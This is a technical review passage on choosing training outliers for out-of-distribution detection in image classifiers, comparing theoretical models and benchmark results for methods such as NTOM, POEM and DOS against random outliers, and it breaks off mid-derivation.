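Chen et al. and Ming et al. each support outlier selection with a proof in a simplified model, but neither proof shows that a few near-boundary outliers work better than many easy ones. In Chen et al.'s model, near-boundary outliers reduce the number of ID images needed, but the number of outliers needed may be enormous. In Ming et al.'s model, random outliers work better than near-boundary ones. Newer theoretical work does show an advantage for hard examples, but under conditions that outlier exposure only partly meets.

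### A ball around the ID data

Chen and colleagues model the ID data as a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. When $d$ is large, nearly all the points lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. The detector accepts everything within a distance $r$ of a chosen centre. OOD data can come from any distribution, as long as almost none lie within $\sigma\sqrt{d} + \sigma\gamma$ of $\mu$ (plus an allowance for perturbations), so $\gamma$ measures the gap between ID and OOD data.

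The difficult part is estimating the centre $\mu$ to within about $\sigma\gamma$, as the detector requires. The average of $n$ ID points misses $\mu$ by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, so estimating it from ID data alone would take about $d/\gamma^2$ points.

Suppose there are also outliers on a sphere around the cloud, a little further out than the ID data. The ID points then only have to locate the centre to within about $\sigma\gamma^2$, which takes about $d/\gamma^4$ points. The learning rule refines this rough estimate by choosing the nearby centre whose ball contains the fewest outliers. With $d = 256$ and $\gamma = 2$, the number of ID points needed falls from 64 to 16, ignoring constant factors. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the outliers don't reduce the number of ID points needed.

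#### What the band of distances does

Chen and colleagues also model a more realistic pool, in which a small fraction $\nu$ lies on the sphere, an equal fraction is ID data, and the rest is very far away. They write that the rule cannot work on such a pool. A distant outlier lies outside the ball wherever the centre is, so it doesn't help distinguish a good centre from a bad one. They therefore keep only outliers whose distance from the rough centre falls within a band around the sphere's radius. This removes the distant outliers and most of the ID points, and they prove that the rule succeeds on what remains.

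They do not prove that it fails without the band, and often it would not. An outlier that adds the same amount to every centre's count has no effect on which centre has the lowest count. Take the example above, put the sphere at $24\sigma$, and let the ball be very slightly smaller. The pool holds 1,000 outliers on the sphere, 1,000 ID points and 98,000 distant outliers. The ball would contain roughly these numbers:

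| Centre of the ball | Sphere outliers | ID points | Distant outliers | Total, whole pool | Total, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| $4\sigma$ off | 91 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,091 | 91 |
| $8\sigma$ off | 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,004 | 4 |

The correct centre has the lowest total with or without selection.

Selection matters more when the sphere is close to the cloud. At $20\sigma$, a ball centred $8\sigma$ off contains fewer than one in 1,000 of the sphere outliers, but it also leaves out about three in 1,000 of the ID points. The rule counts those ID points as outliers, so excluding them makes the wrong centre look better than the correct one. Selecting only points in a narrow band around $20\sigma$ would remove nearly all the ID points and make the correct centre look better again. So selection can help in this model by removing the contaminating ID points,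 while the distant outliers are harmless with or without it. Chen and colleagues' proposition, however, assumes a wide gap between the cloud and the sphere, where contamination has little effect.

#### The price in outliers

The table also shows why the rule can need a huge number of outliers. A ball that is $4\sigma$ off contains 9% of the sphere outliers, but one that is $8\sigma$ off contains only 0.4%, because it has moved away from most of the sphere. With 100 sphere outliers, the second ball would contain none about two-thirds of the time and would then tie with the correct ball.

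In general, Chen and colleagues' bound on the pool size grows as

$$\frac{\exp(C\gamma^4)}{\nu^2\eta^2}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\eta$ is at most 1 and falls as the outliers' coverage of the sphere becomes less even. If $C$ were 1, the numerator would be about 9 million at $\gamma = 2$ and $10^{35}$ at $\gamma = 3$. This is a number of outliers that is sufficient, so the number actually needed could be much smaller. Still, the theorem trades labelled ID images, which are expensive, for outliers, which are cheap. That may be a good trade, but it is nearly the opposite of needing fewer outliers.

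The rule also depends on knowing the sphere's radius. In the example, a ball with a radius of $23\sigma$ would contain almost no sphere outliers, whichever permitted centre was chosen. A ball with a radius of $25\sigma$ would contain all of them if it were centred correctly, so the correct centre would look like the worst choice.

The number of outliers needed no longer grows exponentially if the near-boundary outliers cover the sphere perfectly evenly, because the detector can then use their average as its centre. In the example this takes about 144 sphere outliers, since each is 1.5 times as far out as an ID point, which makes the average proportionally noisier. Selection is essential here because the average of the whole pool would be near the middle of the distant outliers.

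But uneven coverage can easily shift an average. If 10% of the selected outliers sat in one tight clump, they would pull the centre about $2.4\sigma$ towards them, and the detector tolerates a shift of only about $2\sigma$. This could realistically happen, because confidence-ranked selection tends to favour some kinds of image over others.

### Two clouds and an average

Ming and colleagues put the ID data in a cloud around $\mu$ and the pool in an identical cloud around $-\mu$. The OOD data met at test time come from the same cloud as the pool. The detector is a flat boundary through the origin, and training only has to find its direction. With $n$ ID points $x'_i$ and $n$ outliers $x_i$, the estimate is

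$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x'_i - \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)$$

The share of ID data rejected and the share of OOD data accepted both equal the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the margin $M = \mu^\top\hat\theta / (\sigma\|\hat\theta\|)$. A larger margin therefore reduces both kinds of error.

Their Theorem 6.1 covers selected outliers whose average boundary score is at least $-\epsilon$. With high probability,

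$$M \ge \frac{\|\mu\|^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\|\mu\|^{3/2} - \sigma^2\epsilon/2}{2\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right) + \|\mu\|^2}}$$

The right-hand side rises as the selected outliers get closer to the boundary (smaller $\epsilon$). Ming and colleagues take this as the benefit of selection, but the theorem only compares one selection with a slightly looser one, not with random outliers. Applying the same steps to random outliers gives a lower bound on $\mu^\top\hat\theta$ that is twice as high as the bound for outliers exactly on the boundary.

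The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the average of the selected outliers is about as close to $-\mu$ as the average of randomly chosen outliers would be, but the average of outliers on the boundary is at least $\|\mu\|$ away from $-\mu$.

#### The missing comparison

Bounds can mislead, so it is safer to calculate the margins themselves. Let $\sigma = 1$ and $s = \|\mu\|$. With random outliers, the ID average is about $\mu$ and the outlier average about $-\mu$, so half their difference is about $\mu$. Sampling noise adds about $d/2n$ to the squared length of $\hat\theta$. This gives

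$$M_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + d/2n}}$$

Outliers on the boundary have no component along $\mu$. Half the difference is then only $\mu/2$, while the noise stays the same:

$$M_{\text{boundary}} \approx \frac{s^2/2}{\sqrt{s^2/4 + d/2n}} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + 2d/n}}$$

For $s = 3$, $d = 100$ and $n = 50$, switching from random to near-boundary outliers lowers the margin from $9/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.85$ to $9/\sqrt{13} \approx 2.50$ and raises the error rate from about 0.22% to 0.63%. The noise term is four times as large relative to the signal, so near-boundary outliers would need four times as many examples on each side to match random ones.

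Moving the outliers even further away lowers the error rate. If they are centred at $-k\mu$, the noise term becomes $2d/(n(1+k)^2)$, and at $k = 3$ the error rate is about 0.15%. In this model, the easiest outliers are the best to train on. Near-boundary outliers are also rare. Only about one random outlier in 1,100 lies within 0.1 of the boundary, so finding 50 would mean searching about 56,000 candidates.

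The model leaves out the problem that selection is supposed to solve, which is locating the boundary, so this result isn't a general case against selection. The model's boundary has to pass through the origin, so its position is known from the start and only its direction has to be learned. The classifier estimates that direction by averaging, and a distant outlier gives a clearer signal for this than a nearby one. Ming and colleagues' appendix sketches an extension to more varied clouds and shifted OOD data, but its argument relies on the same averaging classifier.

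### Classifiers that ignore distant points

When a classifier has to learn the boundary's position, the choice of training outliers can affect where the boundary ends up. Suppose the ID points are at 0 and 1 on a line, and the outliers are at 3, 10 and 20. A classifier that puts its boundary halfway between the two groups' averages (0.5 and 11) puts it at 5.75, so it wrongly accepts the outlier at 3. If that is the only outlier it trains on, the boundary moves to 1.75 and the classifier rejects all three outliers.

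A support vector machine instead puts the boundary halfway between the closest points of the two groups, at 2. The outliers at 10 and 20 don't affect it, so the nearest outlier alone gives the same boundary as all three. This is probably the clearest sense in which near-boundary outliers need fewer examples, but selecting them here only saves computation and doesn't improve the detector.

The energy loss and the extra-class loss fall between these two cases. Both give easy outliers little or no weight, so they already do some of the selection. This is one reason we can learn little about them from a theorem about plain averages.

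In *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024) sample outliers near the boundary more often. They borrow the idea from AdaBoost, which combines many classifiers and gives more weight to examples that are hard to classify. They liken these examples to support vectors, the points that determine a support vector machine's boundary. Under their probability model, an outlier's chance of selection is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that it is an outlier. One with $p = 0.5$ is about 25 times as likely to be drawn as one with $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$. The method therefore rarely selects the confident mistakes that NTOM selects at $q = 0$. Easy outliers still appear occasionally, whereas a strict cut-off would exclude them.

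#### A loose boundary can be reset

Engineers normally set the threshold after training, which is a problem for the argument about position. The two-cloud model of Mirzaei and colleagues shows how much this matters. Suppose unperturbed OOD data are centred 4 standard deviations from the ID centre. The detector misses 2.3% of them if the training outliers are also at distance 4, but 50% if training outliers at distance 8 have moved the boundary outwards.

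Resetting the threshold to accept 95% of ID data removes the difference. The threshold is then about 1.64 in both cases, and the detector misses about 0.9% of the OOD data. The distance of the training outliers no longer matters, but their direction still does. If the OOD data lie at an angle of 60° to the training outliers, the detector misses about 36% of them.

FPR95 is always computed after resetting the threshold, and AUROC uses no threshold, so near-boundary outliers can only improve either metric by changing how the detector ranks inputs. The two-dimensional picture of a loose line around three clusters doesn't show whether they do, because a loose line with the right shape could be tightened afterwards by changing the threshold.

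### When hard examples provably help

The strongest theoretical case for hard examples comes from ordinary classification. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies a linear classifier with $d$ input dimensions and $m$ labelled examples, trained with squared loss (the squared difference between the classifier's score and a target of +1 or −1). When examples are plentiful, training on all of them gives an error proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$. Training on only about $2d$ of them, chosen from a thin band on each side of the boundary, reduces the error to about $0.23\,d/m$.

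With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% for the full dataset and 0.23% for the best 200 examples. Those 200 lie in a band close to the boundary but not touching it. Using the 200 closest examples instead gives an error of about 0.27%.

The band works because all its examples are almost the same distance from the boundary. A linear score can then be close to +1 for every example on one side and −1 for every example on the other, which leaves very little squared loss. Outside the band, squared loss penalises an easy example with a score of +3 for overshooting its target of +1. Part of the benefit of selection therefore comes from avoiding this penalty on easy examples. Dohmatob associates the slow rate with losses that lack an exponential tail, meaning their penalty does not fade exponentially as an example becomes easier. Cross-entropy, the usual classification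 loss and the basis of the extra-class loss, has such a tail, so selection may help less there.

The theorem makes two other assumptions that matter for outlier exposure. It assumes that the selector is given the direction of the true boundary, which is what training is meant to find. NTOM and POEM have to use their current estimate instead. The theorem also assumes plenty of data. When there are far fewer examples than dimensions, the best strategy is to keep the easiest 54% of examples if the selector is perfect, and all of them if it is poor.

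#### Wrong labels near the boundary

The labels also have to be right. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) compares selections of equal size when data are abundant. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error when the labels and the selector are both excellent, but if the labels come from a flawed source, keeping the easiest examples works best, even with an excellent selector.

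In their model, suppose the labels come from a boundary tilted 10° from the true one. Only 5.6% of all labels are then wrong, but the errors are concentrated near the true boundary. Half the labels are wrong at the boundary, 28% at a distance of 0.1 standard deviations, and 0.2% at 0.5. Someone who keeps the hardest examples therefore keeps most of the mislabeled ones.

In outlier exposure, a cat image hidden in the outlier set and labelled "outlier" is also a mislabelled example among the hardest ones, so the theory fits Chen and colleagues' results with different offsets. The fit is loose because hidden in-distribution images are not the same as labels from a tilted boundary.

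Dohmatob and colleagues also simulated four situations, combining scarce or abundant data with good or poor labels. They compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random subset, at every size up to the full dataset. Using all the data gave the lowest error in every situation except abundant data with good labels, where a small selection of hard examples did better.

### OOD data from somewhere else

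These results on hard examples assume that test inputs resemble the pool the training examples came from, which may not hold in OOD detection. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) bounds the detector's error with this mismatch included. One term of the bound is the error of the detector that differs most from the ideal one on real test data, among all detectors that do as well as possible on the ID data and the training outliers.

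Adding new kinds of outlier rules out some of these detectors, so the worst remaining one is at least as good as the previous worst. Yao and colleagues conclude that more varied outliers lower the bound. In their two-dimensional illustration, a detector trained on outliers from ten classes overfits to them and recognises only part of the OOD region, while one trained on 1,000 classes does better.

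The same inequality implies that discarding outliers can never improve this term, because it can only bring detectors back into the set. Selection need not make a detector worse, though. The result is only an upper bound, and a network with limited training time may do better when trained on the outliers that matter most. The argument also assumes that the pool contains no ID data, so it doesn't apply to removing hidden cats.

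Whether discarding easy outliers does any harm depends on what shapes the detector's accepted region can take. It does no harm in Chen and colleagues' model, where the region is a ball. A ball that excludes nearby outliers on every side also excludes everything further out, so the distant ones add no information. A neural network isn't restricted to a ball, and could learn to reject the nearby outliers while accepting much stranger inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks describes this kind of failure, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw a mild version of it when they gave difficult outliers extra weight.

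## Do selected outliers beat random ones?

On unaltered test images, selected outliers have beaten random ones in some experiments and lost in others. The choice of outlier pool has mattered about as much as the selection method. The most informative experiments change only the selection rule and keep the network, pool, loss and number of outliers the same.

### Comparisons that selection won

Five comparisons of this kind favour selection. In 2020, Chen and colleagues trained ATOM alongside an otherwise identical network that received random outliers. In 2022, Ming and colleagues did the same for POEM, with the energy loss on both sides. These are the FPR95 figures:

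| Year | Method | ID data | Pool | Random outliers | Selected outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ATOM | CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 2.65 | 1.69 |
| 2020 | ATOM | CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 51.50 | 32.30 |
| 2022 | POEM | CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 3.38 | 1.56 |
| 2022 | POEM | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 4.62 | 2.54 |
| 2022 | POEM | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 19.25 | 15.14 |

The POEM results are more reliable because they average five training runs. On CIFAR-100, the gap is about 3.5 times the standard deviation across POEM's runs.

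ATOM's results come from single runs. On CIFAR-10, the gap between random and selected outliers is under one point, and AUROC is nearly the same (99.11% with random outliers, 99.20% with selected ones). The 19-point gap on CIFAR-100 is too large to be noise, but it is weak evidence about hard outliers, because ATOM's offset of 0.5 skipped the harder half of the candidates.

NTOM, the version without adversarial training, had no exact random counterpart in 2020. The closest was SOFL, which also gives the network extra outputs for outliers but draws the outliers at random. NTOM had the lower FPR95 on both CIFAR-10 (1.87% against 2.78%) and CIFAR-100 (36.94% against 43.36%). When Ming and colleagues compared the two with ImageNet-RC as the pool, NTOM was still better on CIFAR-10 (4.38% against 5.41%) but slightly worse on CIFAR-100 (19.96% against 19.32%). All four random methods in their CIFAR-100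 comparison scored between 19.25% and 19.54%, slightly better than NTOM, so greedy selection gave no advantage on the harder dataset even in the paper that makes the strongest case for selection.

### How few is "few"?

POEM selects a new set of 50,000 outliers each epoch, and ATOM and NTOM each select 100,000. Over 100 epochs, that makes 5 million selections for POEM and 10 million each for ATOM and NTOM. These totals are large, but each method scores far more candidates than it selects.

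Ming and colleagues tested fairly directly whether a few selected outliers beat many random ones. On CIFAR-100, they tripled the number of random outliers and kept the energy loss. FPR95 fell only from 19.25% to 19.19%, while POEM, which selects its outliers, reached 15.14% with a third as many. Tripling the random outliers helped AUROC more, raising it from 96.68% to 97.18%, almost halfway to POEM's 97.79%.

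It is also unclear how many new images the tripling added. If the training code drew 50,000 fresh outliers each epoch, it would already have used about 98% of ImageNet-RC's source images over 100 epochs. Tripling the number would then mostly have repeated images the network had already seen.

Experiments with very small numbers of outliers come from anomaly detection, a related problem in which the detector learns a single "normal" class and must reject everything else. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as the normal one and varied the number of random outliers from one up to the whole pool. With about 256 random outliers, an ordinary two-way classifier beat the best earlier method, which used no outliers and had an average AUROC of 91.6%. With the full pool, the classifier reached 97.7%.

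They then used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best candidates so far, to find the single outlier that led to the highest or lowest AUROC on the test set. Because the search used test results, it measures what a perfect selector could achieve and couldn't be used in practice. The detector in these runs learned to map normal images close to one fixed point and outliers away from it. With the best single outlier, it reached 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, roughly what 32 random outliers achieved. With the worst one, it scored 43.3% on CIFAR-10, below the 50% of random guessing. The ordinary classifier was even more sensitive to the choice of outlier, scoring 26.3% with its worst one on the ImageNet classes.

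One well-chosen outlier can replace dozens of random ones, but the best choice was usually not the one most like the normal data. Images with colours similar to those of the normal class were more common among the worst outliers than among the best. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that outliers close to the normal data may be less useful when very few outliers are used. This fits the two-cloud model, in which a distant outlier shows the boundary's direction more clearly.

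Their results don't carry over directly to a classifier with many classes. When they combined all but one of the classes into a single "normal" class, the detectors needed more outliers to do well. Performance also rose with the number of classes among the outliers, although outliers from one class already worked fairly well. For photographs of manufacturing defects, the number of outliers made almost no difference, because random natural images have so little in common with those photographs.

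### Comparisons that selection lost

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues reran the earlier methods on different pools and got much less favourable results. They gave each method as many outliers per epoch as there were ID images. In addition to CIFAR-100, they used ImageNet-10, which consists of ten ImageNet classes, with the other 990 classes as the pool. These are the FPR95 figures, with their own method, DOS, in the last column:

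| ID data | Pool | Loss | Random | NTOM | POEM | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Extra-class | 7.6 | 8.0 | – | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Energy | 9.4 | – | 6.9 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | TI-300K | Extra-class | 39.9 | 50.2 | – | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TI-300K | Energy | 37.7 | 84.7 | 55.7 | 29.4 |
| ImageNet-10 | Other 990 classes | Extra-class | 28.5 | 52.6 | – | 20.7 |

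With ImageNet-RC, NTOM roughly ties with random selection and POEM beats it, which agrees with the 2022 results. With TI-300K, both methods do clearly worse than random selection, and on ImageNet-10 NTOM accepts nearly twice as many OOD images as random selection does.

Gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Across three runs, DOS had a standard deviation of 1.36 points with TI-300K and 0.77 points on ImageNet-10. The other methods have no such figures, but their spread would have to be several times larger than DOS's to make chance a plausible explanation.

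With TI-300K and the extra-class loss, NTOM does worse than random selection mainly on LSUN (resized) and iSUN. It is more than 20 points worse on each, and together they account for over two-thirds of its deficit. On house numbers, NTOM and random selection are almost level (28.4% and 27.8%). LSUN and iSUN both show scenes, and TI-300K excludes images of LSUN and Places classes. NTOM favours images that resemble CIFAR-100 objects, so it may pick even fewer of the remaining scenes than random selection does.

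### Why the results conflict

Pool size is one possible reason, because a small pool keeps bringing back the same hard outliers. Over 100 epochs with up to 400,000 candidates each, NTOM scores each image this many times on average:

| Pool | Images | Times NTOM scores each one | NTOM on CIFAR-100, extra-class outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | 79 million | 0.5 | Better than random (36.94 v 43.36) |
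| ImageNet-RC | 1.28 million | 31 | About level (8.0 v 7.6) |
| TI-300K | 0.3 million | 100 | Worse than random (50.2 v 39.9) |

In a small pool, the same few images that resemble an ID class can be among the hardest candidates in every epoch and so have a large influence on training. The pattern in the table supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the pools also differ in content.

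Jiang and colleagues also varied the pool size on ImageNet-10. NTOM's FPR95 fell from 66.2% with a quarter of the pool to 60.6% with half, 56.0% with three-quarters and 52.6% with all of it. With random outliers and the uniform target, FPR95 fell much less over the same range, from 26.1% to 23.8%. Their figures for random outliers with the extra-class loss are less trustworthy, because three of the four are identical to numbers listed under other methods.

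Pool size doesn't fully explain NTOM's poor results, because NTOM also did badly with the full ImageNet-10 pool of more than 1.2 million images. The fraction of outliers it keeps may also matter. Ten ImageNet classes contain at most 13,000 training images, so NTOM selected at most that many outliers per epoch. From 400,000 candidates, that would be the hardest 3%, whereas Chen and colleagues designed the method to keep 25%. The pool also contains close relatives of many ImageNet classes, and such a narrow selection would favour those images.

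An untuned offset may have hurt greedy selection. Jiang and colleagues ran all methods with default parameters, and they describe greedy selection as taking the outliers with the highest confidence, which suggests an offset of zero. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-100, the best offset lowered ATOM's FPR95 by 17 points compared with an offset of zero. NTOM trailed random selection by only 10 points with TI-300K and the extra-class loss, so a tuned NTOM might have matched it there. But POEM has no offset, and it still did 18 points worse than random selection on the same pool.

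The energy loss probably explains why NTOM did so much worse with it. Its AUROC was 52.4%, so the detector was hardly better than guessing. Under the extra-class loss, the pull of an outlier on the outlier logit never exceeds 1. The energy loss has no such limit. For an outlier whose energy $E$ is below $m_{\text{out}}$, the gradient has size

$$2\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)$$

With $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, an outlier at an energy of −6 has a gradient of size 2, while one at −23, where the ID images are supposed to be, has a gradient of size 36. Greedy selection fills the batch with these low-energy outliers. If many of them resemble ID images, raising their energy will tend to raise the energy of ID images too.

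Jiang and colleagues blame bunching, the tendency of hard outliers to come from a few kinds of image. The nearly twofold imbalance they found between clusters of TI-300K seems too mild to explain a 10-point loss by itself. But six clusters is a coarse division, and the selection could be much more lopsided within each one.

### Taking hard outliers from every region

DOS, short for Diverse Outlier Sampling, tries to keep the selected outliers both hard and varied. For each batch of 64 ID images, it works as follows:

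1. Take a larger group of candidates from the pool and compute their OOD scores and their features with the current network.
2. Scale every feature vector to length one.
3. Divide the candidates into 64 clusters with K-means, which places each point with its nearest cluster centre and moves the centres until the squared distances within clusters stop shrinking.
4. Take the candidate with the lowest OOD score from each cluster.
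5. Train on the 64 ID images and the 64 selected outliers with the extra-class loss.

Suppose we select three of seven candidates. Three are dog-like animals (a coyote at 0.05, a jackal at 0.07 and a dingo at 0.10), two are vehicles (an ambulance at 0.20 and a forklift at 0.45), and two are surfaces (a brick wall at 0.60 and gravel at 0.90). Greedy selection takes the three animals. DOS, with three clusters, takes the coyote, the ambulance and the brick wall.

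Jiang and colleagues define the variety of a selection $S$ of $K$ outliers as the average distance from each one to its nearest neighbour in the selection:

$$\delta(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in S}\ \min_{j \ne i}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

If images in the same group are 0.2 apart and images in different groups are 1.2 apart, the greedy selection has a variety of 0.2 and the DOS selection has 1.2.

The number of clusters determines how greedy DOS is. If it took the 64 hardest candidates from a single cluster, it would be selecting greedily within a batch. If it used as many clusters as candidates, it would keep every candidate, which amounts to random selection. Jiang and colleagues found that detection got worse as they reduced the number of clusters. This is better evidence that variety helps than the comparison with NTOM, because NTOM also differs from DOS in ranking candidates once per epoch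 instead of in every batch.

The quality of the clusters matters as well. On ImageNet-10, they tried four ways of forming them:

| Clustering method | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| K-means | 20.7 |
| Spherical K-means (groups features by direction) | 24.1 |
| Agglomerative (repeatedly merges the closest groups) | 38.4 |
| K-means++ seeding only (picks starting centres, then stops) | 48.2 |

Two of the four versions did worse than random selection, which had an FPR95 of 28.5%. Scaling the features to length one also helped. Without this step, K-means partly groups images by the length of their feature vectors, which tends to be greater for images that the network classifies confidently. Two images with similar content could then land in different clusters.

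DOS beat random outliers in all four direct comparisons above, by 4.4 to 15.5 points. With TI-300K and the extra-class loss, about two-thirds of the gain again came from LSUN (resized) and iSUN, where FPR95 fell from around 40% to around 10%. DOS did worse than random outliers on Places365, where FPR95 rose from 54.9% to 59.6%, so the large average gain doesn't extend to every kind of OOD image.

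It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from hardness. Jiang and colleagues report that outliers selected by DOS have OOD scores similar to those of greedily selected outliers but are more varied, which shows the value of variety among hard outliers. Testing whether hardness adds anything would require taking a random outlier from each cluster instead of the hardest one, and their results tables don't include this control. Variety alone might account for most of DOS's lead over random selection.

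### When some classes are rare

Selecting outliers is also harder when the ID classes differ greatly in size. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the most common class has 500 training images and the rarest has five. A detector tends to reject images from the rare classes, because it was trained on so few of them, and to assign OOD images to the common classes.

Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, select outliers according to which ID classes they resemble. For each batch, they draw three times as many candidates as there are ID images and, for each one, add up the network's probabilities for the rare classes. (Their printed formula includes a logarithm that doesn't fit this description and is probably a mistake.) They sort the candidates by this sum and split them into three equal groups: similar to rare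 classes, neutral, and similar to common classes. For the first three-quarters of training, a third of the selected outliers comes from each group. After that, all come from the neutral group.

In one comparison on long-tailed CIFAR-100, selection was the only change. It lowered FPR95 from 65.81% to 63.33% and raised both AUROC, from 74.15% to 75.29%, and classification accuracy. These FPR95 figures use the same reversed definition as the original outlier-exposure paper, so they are not comparable with the figures above.

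For most of the training run, however, this selection is close to random. It takes a third of each of three equal groups, so every candidate has a one-in-three chance, as in a random draw. The only difference is that each batch is guaranteed an even balance of the groups. The improvement probably comes more from the final quarter, when the network trains on neutral outliers alone. But neutral outliers aren't necessarily hard, because the sum ignores the network's extra output for outliers. An image can therefore count as neutral even when the network already rejects it with near certainty. When Feng and colleagues varied the schedule, a long period of mixed outliers worked better than a long period of neutral ones.

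They also tested NTOM with TI-300K as the pool, and it again did worse than random selection. Its FPR95 was 72.59% on long-tailed CIFAR-100, compared with 68.73% for SOFL, and 36.53% on long-tailed CIFAR-10, compared with 33.67%. These are averages over six runs, with standard deviations below one point. A plain extra-class loss with random outliers did better still on long-tailed CIFAR-100, at 64.90%, although it probably weighted the outlier term differently from NTOM.

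### Why the published figures disagree

The 2022 and 2023 papers report very different FPR95 figures for the same methods, even with the same ID data (CIFAR-100), the same pool (ImageNet-RC) and the same network (DenseNet-101):

| Method | Outliers | Ming and colleagues (2022) | Jiang and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | Random | 19.54 | 10.0 |
| Energy loss | Random | 19.25 | 9.4 |
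| SOFL | Random | 19.32 | 43.4 |
| CCU | Random | 19.27 | 43.0 |
| NTOM | Greedy | 19.96 | 8.0 |
| POEM | Posterior sampling | 15.14 | 6.9 |

The high figures for SOFL and CCU almost certainly come from a different outlier pool. After rounding, they and the AUROC figures match those that Chen and colleagues measured in 2020 with Tiny Images, so Jiang and colleagues seem to have copied the results without retraining the methods on ImageNet-RC. In the table, selection leads two random methods by more than 30 points, but the real difference is small.

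For the other four methods, the later figures are 8 to 12 points lower. Much of this difference probably comes from the cropped LSUN pictures, which have a black border. Jiang and colleagues cut the border off, and the methods they retrained with ImageNet-RC then accepted less than 1% of these pictures. The POEM model Ming and colleagues released accepted half of them, which added about 8 points to its average. The border is also a simpler explanation than traces of image shrinking for POEM's weakness on cropped pictures.

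The released POEM model has an average FPR95 of 12.06% on CIFAR-100, but the five training runs in the paper averaged 15.14%, with a standard deviation of 1.16 points. The released model's result is 2.7 standard deviations below that average, and none of five values can be more than two standard deviations from their own average. The result must therefore come from a sixth run or a different evaluation, and POEM's results may vary more between runs than the paper suggests.

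With the border gone, the test with ImageNet-RC is so easy that it doesn't separate the methods well. Random selection, NTOM, POEM and DOS all accept at most 0.5% of the images from three of the six test sets (iSUN and both versions of LSUN), so differences in average FPR95 come almost entirely from the other three. POEM averages 6.9%, against 9.4% for random outliers with the energy loss, because it does much better on house numbers (18.6% against 34.0%). On Places365, it is slightly worse than random selection (19.5% against 18.6%). NTOM nearly ties with random selection on average, but it is a little better on house numbers and textures and 5 points worse on Places365.

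### Comparisons from 2026

The most recent results for POEM show no clear advantage over random outliers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), published in November, lists it beside random selection with the energy loss. The figures are FPR95 averages over three trials, with standard deviations:

| ID data | Pool | Energy loss, random | POEM | Uniform target, random |
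|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 18.15 ± 0.32 | 17.81 ± 0.78 | 13.76 ± 0.23 |
| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | 66.94 ± 0.01 | 67.81 ± 0.44 | 61.94 ± 0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the difference between POEM and the same method with random outliers is well within the noise, and on ImageNet-1K POEM is slightly worse. Training with the older uniform target and random outliers beats both by at least four points, so the choice of loss mattered more here than the choice of outliers.

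Short training may have put POEM at a disadvantage. The experiments fine-tuned a trained network for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet-1K, whereas the original 2022 experiments trained for 100 epochs. If the ImageNet-1K runs followed the original procedure, a quarter of their training used outliers from POEM's first selection, which is nearly arbitrary.

Making existing outliers harder, as DivOE does, did help in the same comparison. DivOE reached 11.66% on CIFAR-10 and 60.12% on ImageNet-1K, each about two points better than using the uniform target with unaltered random outliers.

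Other current benchmarks leave out selection altogether. In May 2026, Wan and colleagues compared outlier-exposure methods on OpenOOD v1.5 but did not include NTOM, POEM or DOS. OpenOOD v1.5 is a standard set of tests that separates near-OOD images, whose classes resemble the ID classes, from far-OOD images such as handwritten digits and textures. Ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 wrongly accepted 30.73% of the near-OOD images and 54.82% of the far-OOD ones, so these tests still leave much room for improvement.

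It does include DOE and DAL, which search for worst-case changes to the outliers instead of selecting hard ones. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, both lowered FPR95 on the far images, to 45.38% and 47.33%, but raised it on the near images, to 37.84% and 35.28%. If harder outliers mainly tightened the boundary around the ID data, detection should have improved most on the near images. Random outliers may already have prepared the detector well for those images, because the outlier pool and one of the two near-OOD test sets both came from Tiny ImageNet, though with different classes. On CIFAR-10, neither method beat ordinary outlier exposure on near or far images.

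## What does selection cost in accuracy and compute?

Selecting outliers has usually changed classification accuracy by about one percentage point or less, though in one experiment it lowered accuracy by more than five. The choice of loss often matters more. NTOM's scoring makes a training run about 50% longer, POEM doubles its length, and ATOM, which also perturbs outliers, takes four times as long as ordinary outlier exposure.

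### How an outlier can hurt a class it resembles

A school bus is an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but it has wheels and a boxy shape, which the classifier uses to recognise trucks. Training the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on the bus weakens the link between these features and the truck class, so real trucks can score lower too.

The last layer shows how this happens. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features $\phi(x)$. One training step on an outlier $x'$, applied to this layer alone, changes the logit of class $k$ for another image $x$ by

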